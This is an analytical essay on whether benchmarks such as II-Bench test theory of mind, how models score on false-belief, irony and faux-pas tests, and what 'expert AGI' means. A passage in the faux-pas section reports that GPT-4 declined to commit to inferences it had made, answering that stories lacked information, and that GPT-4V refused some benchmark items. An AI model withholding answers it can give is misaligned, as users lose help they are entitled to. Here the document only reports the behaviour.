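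The II-Bench paper's claim about theory of mind is also in tension with a passage a few paragraphs earlier, where Liu and colleagues write that recent studies have shown multimodal models to be "capable of understanding human minds". The title of Street and colleagues' paper similarly says that language models match adults on higher-order theory of mind. If both statements were right, a lack of theory of mind would be unlikely to explain low scores on II-Bench. The later claim in the MetaphorStar paper that current models lack theory of mind contradicts the work that its own sources cite.

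Zhang and Niu have become more careful about comparisons with people. They removed "human-like" from the title of their paper on LAD, the method that raised scores by supplying context, and in an appendix to the current version they call the design "an engineering analogy, not a model of human cognition". They compare the first stage to a person's quick impression followed by closer analysis, and the search stage to looking up an unfamiliar reference. They compare the reasoning stage to inferring intent, citing a paper on theory of mind in language models, but they don't claim that LAD has or needs theory of mind. Their list of the background knowledge an image may depend on includes conventions, social roles, events, idioms and puns, but not anyone's beliefs.

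### Whether benchmarks label the mental states involved

None of the four main benchmarks discussed so far (II-Bench, CII-Bench, DEEPEVAL and InsightVision) has such labels, and their existing labels don't help much. About 78% of the II-Bench images, for example, are labeled "metaphor", which covers both physical and mental metaphors. Neither II-Bench nor CII-Bench has a label for irony, the device that psychologists have most often linked to second-order theory of mind.

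The two II-Bench labels that come closest to minds are "psychology", one of the domains, and "personification", which means giving human traits to things. If the models of 2024 had particular trouble with minds, they might have fallen further behind people on these questions. They didn't:

| II-Bench questions | Average of 20 models | Average person | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (1,399) | 63.3% | 90.3% | 27.1 points |
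| Personification (128) | 66.8% | 94.1% | 27.3 points |
| Psychology (152) | 59.0% | 86.6% | 27.6 points |

This is weak evidence, because labeling an image as psychology or personification doesn't reliably show whether interpreting it requires theory of mind. An image about anxiety can belong to the psychology domain without requiring anyone to track a belief, and a smiling sun is personification but hardly tests theory of mind.

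Better labels already exist for cartoons used in studies of people. *Can theory of mind deficits be measured reliably*, a study of Alzheimer's disease, used 15 cartoons from Gallagher and colleagues. Five were slapstick or behavioural jokes, five involved ignorance or a false belief (first-order theory of mind), and five involved deception (second-order). In *A Complexity Science Account of Humor*, three raters scored up to 50 visual puns from 0 to 2 for how much theory of mind each needed.

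The levels are not always easy to count. The Alzheimer's study classifies deception as second-order, while some of the researchers whom Bosco and colleagues cite classify it as first-order. The second-order label makes sense if the viewer has to understand that one character wants another to believe something false, and the first-order label makes sense if the viewer only has to notice the false belief. Annotators for an AI benchmark would need a rule for such cases, and could then follow Samson and colleagues in keeping only images on which at least four of five raters agree. It would be better to apply the rule to individual questions, since one image can support questions of different orders, as the therapist comic shows.

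## What direct tests of theory of mind show about models

Psychologists have more direct ways to test theory of mind than asking about cartoons, and researchers have been giving these tests to language models since at least 2023. The II-Bench paper cites two such studies, in which GPT-4 did about as well as people on most of the questions.

### How a false-belief test works

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave models and people written versions of the false-belief task. For example, Anna might put her keys in a box and leave the room, after which Ben moves them to a cupboard. When Anna comes back, she should look in the box, because she didn't see Ben move the keys. In a control version, Ben moves something else and the keys stay where they were. Someone who always names the last place in the story fails both versions,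 so the control helps to explain wrong answers. It is less useful for explaining right answers, because a model that always names the place where Anna put the keys passes both versions without considering what Anna knows.

Strachan and colleagues also suggest that the test may be easier for a model than for a person. People have to set aside their own knowledge of where the keys are, which a model with no viewpoint of its own may not need to do.

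### What GPT-4 could do by early 2024

In 2023, Strachan and colleagues ran five tests on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B, with 15 separate chats per test. They compared the results with those of about 50 people per test. For the tests that were already public, they wrote new items in case the models had memorised the old ones.

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Near perfect, like people | Near perfect, like people | Near perfect, like people |
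| Irony | Above people | Below people | Below people |
| Hints, such as "It's a bit hot in here" | Above people | Level with people | Below people |
| Strange Stories | Above people | Level with people | Below people |
| Faux pas | Below people | Below people | Above people |

GPT-4's leads on irony and hints were barely statistically significant. Still, understanding irony is the closest of these abilities to what is needed to understand a satirical cartoon, and GPT-4 had no trouble with it in text. The other two models had trouble with irony even though they passed the false-belief test, so passing that test doesn't guarantee an understanding of irony.

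Follow-up experiments reversed the impression from the faux pas results that GPT-4 had failed and Llama 2 had excelled. In one story, Jill has just bought new curtains, and Lisa tells her they are horrible. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 tended to reply that the story didn't provide enough information. When the researchers asked instead whether Lisa more likely knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered correctly every time, so it had made the inference but had been too cautious to commit to it.

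Llama 2 had the opposite problem. The expected answer to the key question is always no, so a model that always assumes the speaker didn't know will score perfectly. Strachan and colleagues wrote new stories in three versions, in which the speaker's remark suggested ignorance, knowledge or neither. GPT-4 adjusted its answers to all three, but Llama 2 gave much the same answers when the remark suggested knowledge as when it suggested neither. GPT-4V's refusals on II-Bench, some of which cited insufficient information, may be another case of caution being scored as a failure to understand.

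Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) tested longer chains of mental states in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*. They wrote seven stories of about 200 words, each with 20 true-or-false statements. Half were about what characters think or feel, and half were factual statements of similar grammatical complexity. They count the reader's own thought as the first order, so their second to sixth orders are the first to fifth in the usual psychological sense.

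| Nested mental states | Order in the study | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Second | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 2 | Third | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| 3 | Fourth | 73% | 79% | 82% |
| 4 | Fifth | 82% | 77% | 98% |
| 5 | Sixth | 93% | 71% | 82% |
| All | | 89% | 84% | 90% |

GPT-4's lead over adults at the sixth order was six answers out of 56, which wasn't statistically significant, though the abstract states that GPT-4 exceeded adults. The 56 answers came from only 14 statements, each presented in four ways. Street and colleagues suggest that the complex grammar of such statements may burden people but not GPT-4, in which case the highest orders partly test grammar.

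In this study, "adult level" means the accuracy of a majority vote. More than 29,000 people in the UK each judged one statement, and the researchers took the majority's answer among about 50 people as the human answer to each statement. GPT-4 was level with the resulting human score of 90%, which is probably higher than the average person would score.

The scores on factual statements make the result more convincing. GPT-4 scored 94.3% on these and people scored 97.5%. On statements about mental states, GPT-4 scored 5.7 points lower and people scored 7.1 points lower, so GPT-4 had no special difficulty with mental states, at least in these stories. Street and colleagues still don't conclude that the scores show theory of mind in the human sense.

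### Small changes that reverse the answer

Models can pass theory-of-mind tests and then fail on slightly different stories. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, started from a story in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She reads the label but can't see inside. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that Sam believes the bag contains chocolate. Ullman then changed the story so that Sam should no longer believe this.

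| Change to the story | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| None (chocolate is the right answer) | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam that it's popcorn, and she believes her | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. If a machine correctly answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 but fails on 213 × 261, it probably memorised answers rather than learning to multiply.

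Small details can shift the method's results in either direction, though. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 gave a better answer when the prompt was about what Sam, delighted with her find, loves eating, favouring popcorn by 58% to 36%. Ullman had originally reported an error on that prompt too, but it depended on an accidental double space in the story.

Natalie Shapira and colleagues tested the alterations more systematically. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) reports that in those tests, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each right only 18.8% of the time on the transparent containers, where guessing between the two options would have scored 50%. Shapira and colleagues concluded that the models relied on shortcuts, such as matching the story to a familiar pattern. *ToMBench* (2024), which introduces a broader set of tests, calls this worry by its common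 name, "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's movements.

Pi and colleagues looked for the step at which the models went wrong. They added one piece of information at a time to 14 stories about transparent containers and ran each version 20 times.

| What the story adds | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| "See-through" replaces "transparent" | 20% |
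| She looks at the container after reading the label | 40% |
| She looks at the container and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks at the container and recognises what is inside | 90% |

The last two versions differ only in what she recognises, so the story's length can't explain the jump to 90%. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was failing to make the common-sense inference that someone who looks at a transparent container recognises its contents. The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) similarly describes 2025 work that traces many of the errors to missed inferences about the world.

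This is a good reply to the claim that GPT-4 only matches patterns, but it doesn't fully refute that claim. Recognising something is a mental state, and inferring what people know from what they can see is a basic part of theory of mind. Pi and colleagues told the model that the character recognises the popcorn, so it had less to infer about the character's mental state.

Another reply is that people also make these mistakes. Strachan and colleagues gave altered stories to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) point out in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that the models still did significantly worse than people. Ullman called the alterations trivial in 2023, but the 2025 paper warns that they also test physical reasoning and that a failure may have nothing to do with reasoning about minds.

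Hu and colleagues trace much of the dispute over whether models have theory of mind to two meanings of "having" it. One is giving the same answers as people, and the other is reaching them by the same kind of computation. They illustrate the first with the mirror test, which an animal passes by touching a red mark on its forehead that it sees in a mirror. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm whenever it detects red, and it would pass without recognising itself. The positive and negative findings about models can both be right, because most of the positive ones concern the models' answers, while most of the negative ones are attempts to show that the computation is different.

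II-Bench measures only answers, so it can't show how a model reached them. A more informative benchmark would vary one relevant fact, as Ullman did. In the comic where a patient talks to a distracted therapist, for example, an artist could turn the patient's head so that he sees the therapist ignoring him. A model that still described the patient as unaware would be relying on the stock joke rather than the picture.

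### Predicting a move and using the prediction

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken for another reason. The benchmarks test whether a model can predict what someone will do ("literal theory of mind"), but not whether it acts sensibly on that prediction ("functional theory of mind"). With people, we assume that the first ability leads to the second.

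Their main example is rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that plays the same move 100 times in a row. A win is worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. They measure how much a model loses by not playing the best reply:

regret per round = (best possible total − actual total) / number of rounds

A player who always makes the best reply wins every round and has a regret of 0, while one who plays at random averages 0 points and has a regret of 1.

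| Model | Opponent's moves predicted | Regret if it had followed its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama 2 almost always predicted its opponent's move correctly but played no better than chance. The DeepSeek model, which was trained to reason, played almost perfectly but was much worse at stating what its opponent would do. Its regret rose to 0.91 against an opponent whose moves depended on the model's own moves.

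One objection is that playing all three moves equally often is the safest strategy against an opponent who might exploit any pattern. Riemer and colleagues answer that models need to adapt because, in practice, they meet people and systems that don't play optimally.

It's less clear that the experiment is about theory of mind. When the researchers told Llama 3 70B the opponent's actual next move, it still had a regret of 0.24, about three times that of a simple program that learned from past rounds. Choosing paper when you know the opponent will play rock doesn't require theory of mind, so at least part of the failure has another cause. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the problem a "knowing-doing gap", which is a better description because it doesn't assume a social cause.

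Riemer and colleagues accept that prediction alone is enough when people only want insight from a model. Interpreting a cartoon is mostly that kind of task, but a model could still show a similar gap. It might correctly answer that the patient thinks the therapist is listening, then fail to use this when explaining the joke. Asking both what the patient believes and why the cartoon is funny would show whether the model misses the patient's belief or doesn't apply it.

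### Tests with pictures and video

A few benchmarks test theory of mind with images or video. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) describes MMToM-QA as a rare example. Its questions are about a person's activity at home, and models can get the evidence as video, text or both. MuMA-ToM extends the idea to several people, whose beliefs and goals models have to infer from video and text. These benchmarks are much closer to the false-belief test than II-Bench is, because their questions are explicitly about mental states.

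Nam, Ahn and colleagues, in *VAGUE*, a 2025 benchmark, test whether models can work out what a speaker wants. There are 1,677 images, from films and from cameras that people wore in daily life, and each comes with an indirect remark to someone in the picture. In one, people are sitting around a poorly lit dining table, and the speaker asks whether someone forgot to pay the electricity bill. The right answer is that the listener should adjust the lamp. The distractors are:

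- checking for billing errors, which takes the remark literally
- opening the curtains, though there are none in the picture
- checking a candle, which belongs to a different scene altogether

On a sample of 400 questions, people were right 94% of the time and the best model 72.3%.

| | Correct | Took the remark literally | Chose something that didn't fit the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72.3% | 60 | 51 |
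| GPT-4o | 62.3% | 63 | 88 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.3% | 73 | 86 |
| People | 94.0% | 4 | 20 |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better, as newer models have on image implication.

Nam and colleagues conclude that models perceive images but don't reason well with them. This is close to the claim that models grasp surface content but miss implication, and the evidence is again mixed. Most of the smaller models' errors were literal readings, which is consistent with that claim. But 58% of GPT-4o's errors and 54% of Gemini's were answers that didn't match the image.

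An experiment with captions separates the two problems better. On the full set, GPT-4o scored 64.6% from the images and 68.9% when given only a short caption it had written itself. With captions, answers that didn't fit the picture fell from 367 to 282, but GPT-4o still took about one remark in seven literally (226 with images and 240 with captions).

That is surprising because the older GPT-4 beat people at understanding hints in Strachan and colleagues' tests. Differences between the tests could explain it. Strachan and colleagues' stories supply the context a reader needs, and the model answers in its own words. In VAGUE, a caption of two or three sentences may leave out a necessary detail such as the lamp, and the options always include a tempting literal answer. GPT-4o also wrote the remarks and options, which people then rated and filtered, so the wording may be less natural than in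 tests by psychologists. Nam and colleagues didn't test people on the captions, so we don't know how much of the difficulty comes from missing details.

### Why models could pass the stories and fail the images

In the study by Street and colleagues, GPT-4 scored about two points below people on the statements about mental states. On II-Bench, GPT-4V, the version that takes images, scored 24 points below people. At least three explanations could reconcile these results.

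**The stories make models look more capable than they are.** GPT-4's failures with transparent containers support this explanation, as do two tests described in the 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models*. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored just above chance on one, and even strong models trail people on the other, particularly on false beliefs. If GPT-4 never had robust theory of mind, that lack could still explain failures on images. But shortcuts can't easily explain how GPT-4 distinguished the three versions of the faux pas stories, which were new and differed only in what the speaker seemed to know.

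**The ability doesn't carry over to images.** A written story usually states who was in the room, who saw what and who "doesn't know what happened", while a cartoon shows a man looking away and leaves the viewer to infer the rest. When Pi and colleagues spelled out a single step of this inference, GPT-4's score rose from 20% to 90%, so a model that needs such help would struggle with pictures. The VAGUE captions raised GPT-4o's score by only about four points. In earlier experiments with the New Yorker cartoons, GPT-4 still trailed people by almost ten points when it worked from human descriptions. Difficulty with images therefore explains part of the gap between models and people, but some of it remains when the picture is described in words.

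**The image tests measure something other than theory of mind.** Many II-Bench images, such as the clock logo, can be explained without mentioning anyone's beliefs, and models trailed people by no more on the psychology questions than on the rest. A model could have excellent theory of mind and still not know what a symbol stands for. This seems the most likely explanation for much of the II-Bench gap, though the other two could still apply to the cartoons that do depend on a belief.

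Comparing scores across many models would help to decide between the explanations. A simple correlation wouldn't be enough, because stronger models tend to do better on everything. Researchers would have to remove the effect of general ability with a partial correlation:

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Here x is the theory-of-mind score, y is the image-implication score and z is a measure of general ability, such as performance on reasoning problems that involve no people. A high correlation between x and y can be weak evidence of a shared ability beyond general ability. For example, if x and y correlate at 0.80, but z correlates with x at 0.90 and with y at 0.85, the partial correlation between x and y is only about 0.15.

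The three explanations predict different patterns:

| Explanation | What the scores should show, apart from general ability |
|---|---|
| The stories overstate the ability | Image scores correlate with altered stories but not with standard ones |
| The ability doesn't carry over | Models handle a scene in words but fail on the same scene as a picture, and image scores follow visual skill |
| The image tests measure something else | Image scores correlate with neither kind of story, even among models that see well |

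The standard false-belief test would be useless for this purpose because all three models in the study by Strachan and colleagues were nearly perfect on it, and a score that doesn't vary can't correlate with anything. With 20 models, as in the original II-Bench study, a partial correlation would have to exceed about 0.46 to be statistically significant. That threshold assumes the models are independent, but many of them share training data or are versions of one another.

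Hu and colleagues proposed a related study in 2025 to test whether models' skill at irony predicts their skill at false-belief tasks. They cite two early findings that suggest a link. In one, a model handled non-literal language mostly as humans do, except where it had to represent mental states. In the other, models struggled most with humour and irony.

The papers that introduced II-Bench, CII-Bench, DEEPEVAL and MetaphorStar don't report theory-of-mind scores for the models they tested, so they don't supply the correlation. Published scores overlap only slightly. Three models appear in both the II-Bench and VAGUE results:

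| | II-Bench | VAGUE, sample of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o | 72.6% | 62.3% |
| Idefics2-8B | 67.7% | 57.0% |
| Average person | 90.3% | 94.0% |

Three models are far too few for a meaningful correlation. But all three trailed people by at least 14 points more on VAGUE, where every question is about what a speaker wants, than on II-Bench. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks' distractors differ, but it suggests that these models had trouble inferring intentions from pictures and that VAGUE showed this more clearly than II-Bench.

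## What "expert AGI" means and what these scores say about it

Expert AGI has a fairly precise published definition but no accepted test. The phrase appeared in two papers between November 2023 and June 2024 before II-Bench adopted it without the definition.

### From a level on a scale to a closing phrase

The definition comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). *Levels of AGI* compares nine earlier definitions of AGI, then proposes rating AI systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is how wide a range of tasks it does that well.

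| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems at this level | General systems in September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | AlphaGo | None |
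| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. For example, the comparison group for writing in English is people who are literate and fluent in English. An Expert AGI has to reach the 90th percentile of such groups on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert Narrow AI, Expert because it makes better pictures than most people can draw and Narrow because it only makes pictures. By the same reasoning, a model that read cartoons better than 90% of skilled viewers would be an expert at reading cartoons, but its score wouldn't show whether it could do anything else.

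The "Expert" level is also specific to the scale by Morris and colleagues. In July 2024, a month after the II-Bench preprint, Fortune (2024) contrasted that scale with OpenAI's five-step scale, which has a step for AI that does the work of a whole organisation. If a paper mentions expert AGI without citing Morris and colleagues, readers therefore have to guess what the term means.

*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) did cite them. Its benchmark has 11,500 questions with pictures, mostly from college exams and textbooks, and the paper explains how the benchmark relates to expert AGI. The definition compares AI with skilled adults, and universities write exams to assess such adults, so college exams are a natural starting point. The benchmark covers 30 subjects for breadth and includes problems that call for tools such as the Fourier transform for depth.

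Yue and colleagues think strong performance on MMMU should be necessary for Expert AGI. But they call it "not a *sufficient* test for Expert AGI" because no one knows which score corresponds to the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and because an AGI would have to do much more than pass exams.

Their own human baseline illustrates the first problem. The "experts" were 90 college seniors, three for each subject, who answered 30 questions each and could consult their textbooks. The worst, middle and best expert scores were 76.2%, 82.6% and 88.6%. A college senior studying medicine is a skilled adult only in a loose sense, and three people are too few to locate a 90th percentile. The chance that at least one of n randomly chosen people is above it is

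1 − 0.9ⁿ

A random group of three people has only a 27% chance of including someone at or above the 90th percentile, and it takes 29 people to raise that chance to 95%. The CII-Bench baseline also comes from three students, so it has the same problem.

### What II-Bench kept

MMMU and II-Bench share several authors, and the II-Bench conclusion ends with almost the same sentence as the MMMU abstract, with the benchmark's name changed. Both sentences express the belief that the benchmark will "stimulate the community to build" the next generation of models.

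| | MMMU | II-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of expert AGI | 90th percentile of skilled adults, citing Morris and colleagues | None |
| Argument for the link | College exams assess skilled adults | None |
| Range | 30 college subjects | One task, with images from six domains |
| Is a high score necessary? | Yes | Not discussed |
| Is a high score sufficient? | No | Not discussed |

Liu and colleagues don't cite Morris and colleagues. They refer to "expert" AGI in the abstract, "sophisticated" AGI in the introduction and "Expert AGI" in the conclusion. They probably didn't have a particular percentile in mind.

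The closest thing to a caveat in the II-Bench paper is a remark after the conclusion that the benchmark covers only part of human knowledge. Yue and colleagues put their caveat in the introduction, next to the claim it qualifies.

### Whether an expert system would have to read cartoons

A better argument than the one Liu and colleagues imply would be that people understand cartoons without special training, so an expert-level general system should be able to as well. If a model couldn't, that would count against calling it an expert AGI, even though success would prove little.

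Morris and colleagues write that to show a system is not an AGI at a given level, one need only find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do adequately, so a benchmark for that purpose doesn't have to cover everything. II-Bench might also reveal failures that exams miss. Liu and colleagues complain that existing benchmarks, including MMMU, mostly test knowledge or simple image understanding.

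Bayes' rule shows why failure would be more informative than success:

odds after the test = odds before × P(result | expert AGI) / P(result | not expert AGI)

As a made-up example, suppose 95% of expert AGIs and 50% of other systems would pass a cartoon test. Passing would then multiply the odds that a system is an expert AGI by 1.9, and failing would divide them by 10. If 80% of other systems would pass, passing would multiply the odds by only about 1.2.

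The share of systems short of expert AGI that can pass image-implication benchmarks is probably rising. GPT-4o-mini is not an expert AGI, but it matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the full II-Bench when given web search and some preparatory steps.

The argument from failure is sound, but it gives little reason to call the goal "expert" AGI. Most of the people who took II-Bench were presumably ordinary viewers, and they averaged about 90%. A general system that couldn't match them would fall short of Competent AGI, the level below Expert. To tell the two levels apart, researchers would need scores from people who are unusually good at reading images, such as political cartoonists, art historians or picture editors.

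They would also need a better answer key. Students wrote the current one, and an expert who sees more in a picture than those students did may lose marks as a result.

The definition itself is also somewhat unclear. Morris and colleagues expect an AGI to pass a very high percentage of tasks at its level, but probably not all of them, since people's abilities are uneven too. That is hard to reconcile with their rule that a single kind of failure rules a system out. If a model did everything else at expert level but missed the point of satirical drawings, they would have to choose between the two statements.

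The definition also doesn't support the link between expert AGI and theory of mind in the II-Bench conclusion. Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it, so a model that recognised satire purely from convention would get as much credit as one that worked out the cartoonist's intention. Evidence that models need theory of mind to read cartoons would matter to psychologists, but it would not change a model's level.

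### Whether II-Bench scores follow exam scores

If II-Bench measures part of a general ability, models that do well on it should also do well on other broad tests. Neither team reports this comparison, but eight models appear in both sets of results:

| Model | MMMU | II-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 55.7% | 65.9% |
| Qwen-VL-MAX | 46.8% | 74.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 44.7% | 73.8% |
| Yi-VL-34B | 41.6% | 67.9% |
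| InternLM-XComposer2-VL | 38.2% | 62.1% |
| BLIP-2 FLAN-T5-XXL | 34.0% | 57.8% |
| InstructBLIP-T5-XXL | 33.8% | 56.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 32.9% | 53.4% |

Apart from GPT-4V, the models rank in the same order on both tests, and their scores correlate at about 0.99. This gives some support to a modest version of the claim, that image implication draws on whatever makes models good at many things. It also counts against the idea that II-Bench reveals a capacity that exam questions miss, because for these seven models one could have predicted the cartoon scores almost perfectly from the exam scores.

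GPT-4V is a large exception. It led MMMU by nine points but came fourth of the eight on II-Bench, and including it lowers the correlation to about 0.72. Refusals and unreadable answers lowered its II-Bench score by less than two points, so they don't explain its position. Perhaps GPT-4V was better at answering exam questions than at interpreting cartoons. Eight models from 2023 and 2024 aren't enough to confirm this, but anyone with access to current models could easily repeat the comparison.

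### How much theory of mind counts

Two more detailed accounts of AGI have appeared since II-Bench. Both break general intelligence into ten parts and include theory of mind.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from about a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI.

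Theory of mind is worth 2 of those points. It falls under "on-the-spot reasoning", alongside deduction, induction, planning and adaptation. In the sample question, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and a shopper named Mary picks it up and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary is likely to know about the mould.

GPT-5 got both points for theory of mind and 57 points overall. Four months later, Zhang, Niu and Li wrote in the MetaphorStar paper that current models lack theory of mind.

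Neither side's evidence is conclusive, because the points depend on which tests a grader picks. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 no points for theory of mind, although earlier studies by Strachan and colleagues and by Street and colleagues had found that it did about as well as people on most of their questions. A grader who trusted those two studies would have given GPT-4 at least one point.

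None of the ten parts has an entry for understanding what a picture implies. The nearest entries are perception (4 points), common sense (2), culture (2) and theory of mind (2), so a cartoon benchmark is relevant to at most about a tenth of the total. GPT-5 scored 7 of these 10 points, losing two for perception and one for culture. By this rough accounting, theory of mind did not limit GPT-5's score.

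*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind framework with ten faculties. Three of the researchers also worked on *Levels of AGI*. One of the faculties, social cognition, consists of reading social cues, theory of mind, and social skills such as cooperation and negotiation. The framework lists image understanding separately, under perception, and knowledge of society and culture under memory.

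They don't weight the faculties. Evaluators would work out what percentage of people a system outperforms on each faculty and report all ten results as a profile. They say a system that scores below the human median on any faculty has "significant cognitive weaknesses".

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People for comparison | A well-educated adult | A representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education |
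| Place of theory of mind | One of five parts of on-the-spot reasoning | One of three parts of social cognition |
| Effect of having none | Lowers the total to 98% at best | May put a whole faculty below the median |

The same missing ability can therefore look trivial or serious depending on how the results are combined. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total could be misleading, since a system could score 90% overall but 0% on long-term memory, and would in effect have amnesia. They too recommend reporting the profile as well as the total.

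*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a June 2026 paper that compares definitions of AGI, praises this kind of definition for specifying whom AI has to match, but notes that designers still choose the weights and how to add them up. It concludes that the systems tested in 2025 don't meet the standard of a well-educated adult, because they would have to match people across the whole profile.

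Burnell and colleagues also set out requirements for a suitable test, and II-Bench meets few of them. They want tasks that isolate a particular ability, but a II-Bench question can depend on visual perception, cultural knowledge, inference or all three. They want private questions, but anyone can download the II-Bench images. They also want several question formats, independent checks, and human test-takers who work under the same conditions as the models.

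In fairness to Liu and colleagues, few benchmarks would pass. Burnell and colleagues list social cognition among the areas where existing tests have large gaps, and *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public contest to build the missing tests. Cartoons could be among them. Burnell and colleagues treat social cognition as drawing on several other faculties at once, and they want to know how well a system combines them. Cartoons that depend on a character's false belief would test this if they were accompanied by separate tests of visual perception and cultural knowledge.

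### Mathematics and cartoons in 2026

Events since II-Bench's release don't fit well with how Liu and colleagues pictured progress toward AGI. When they called the benchmark a milestone, they pictured a series of stages, one of which was interpreting images.

By December 2026, AI had resolved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. In "Quantifying the mathocalypse", a post that month on the forum LessWrong, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. In September 2026, eight recent models scored between 58% and 88% on the English half of S100, though the relay may have lowered some of those scores. AI was thus producing new mathematics before anyone had shown that it could interpret satirical drawings as well as an average viewer.

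A single scale is a poor measure of exceptional ability in one field. On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics in 2025. Proving a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for a century would not raise its total, because the scale stops at what a well-educated adult can do. Morris and colleagues' framework would recognize such a proof, but only as superhuman narrow ability. A system's general level in that framework depends on how it does on most tasks, so a system that was brilliant at mathematics but mediocre elsewhere would still rank low.

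A single score is still a reasonable summary of progress, because models tend to improve in many areas at once. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, scores rose in seven of the ten areas that Hendrycks and colleagues measured and fell in none. Mathematics went from 4 to 10 points and visual processing from 0 to 4. The overlap between MMMU and II-Bench also suggests this. But a total can't be used to predict which abilities will come first. A reader can't infer how well a model does mathematics from an 85% score on II-Bench, or how well it interprets cartoons from its proof of a famous theorem.

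For this reason, II-Bench scores are easier to defend as one part of a profile of a model's abilities than as a measure of its progress toward AGI. If a model's II-Bench score stayed low while its other scores rose, that would be worth knowing whether or not anyone considered improvement on II-Bench a step toward AGI.

### Older and broader criticism

Raji, Bender and colleagues objected to this kind of claim well before II-Bench, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). They describe how the field treats a few influential benchmarks as stand-ins for general ability and frames the problems behind them as milestones on the way to flexible AI. They argue that this framing has problems of construct validity, because a particular set of questions can't measure general progress. The phrase "significant milestone" in the II-Bench conclusion is a clear example of this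 framing.

Morris and colleagues took this criticism into account in their proposal. Citing Raji and colleagues, they recommend avoiding measures that are easy to automate but miss the skills people value, and they declined to propose a benchmark of their own. They expect that open-ended tasks, although harder to score, will reflect real use better than traditional tests do. Six-option questions about cartoons are easy to automate. The open-answer version is closer to what Morris and colleagues recommend, but its scores depend on another model's judgement.

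The problem isn't peculiar to cartoons. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from the research literature. About half of the papers discussed whether their benchmark was valid, and nearly all had a weakness in at least one area. *EvalSafetyGap*, a 2026 survey of failures in AI evaluation, gives more of the review's figures:

- Bean and colleagues screened 46,114 articles from six major venues, published between 2018 and 2024.
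- Only 16% of the 445 (about 71) used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
- 27% (about 120) relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever material is easy to get.

Bean and colleagues acknowledge limits to their counts. They used GPT-4o mini for the first round of screening, which may have wrongly excluded some papers, and only a few people reviewed each remaining paper. Their sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. These limits could shift the percentages but are unlikely to overturn a finding as broad as "nearly all".

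Liu and colleagues report their main II-Bench scores without a margin of error. As *EvalSafetyGap* notes, that omission doesn't make a result wrong, and the gap between models and people in 2024 was far too large to be chance. The claim about expert AGI has a more basic weakness, which better statistics wouldn't fix. It has little of any of the kinds of evidence for validity that *EvalSafetyGap* distinguishes. II-Bench covers one of the many tasks the definition mentions. Its scores rise with MMMU scores, at least among a few old models, but nobody has shown that a high score predicts how a model will do at other work.

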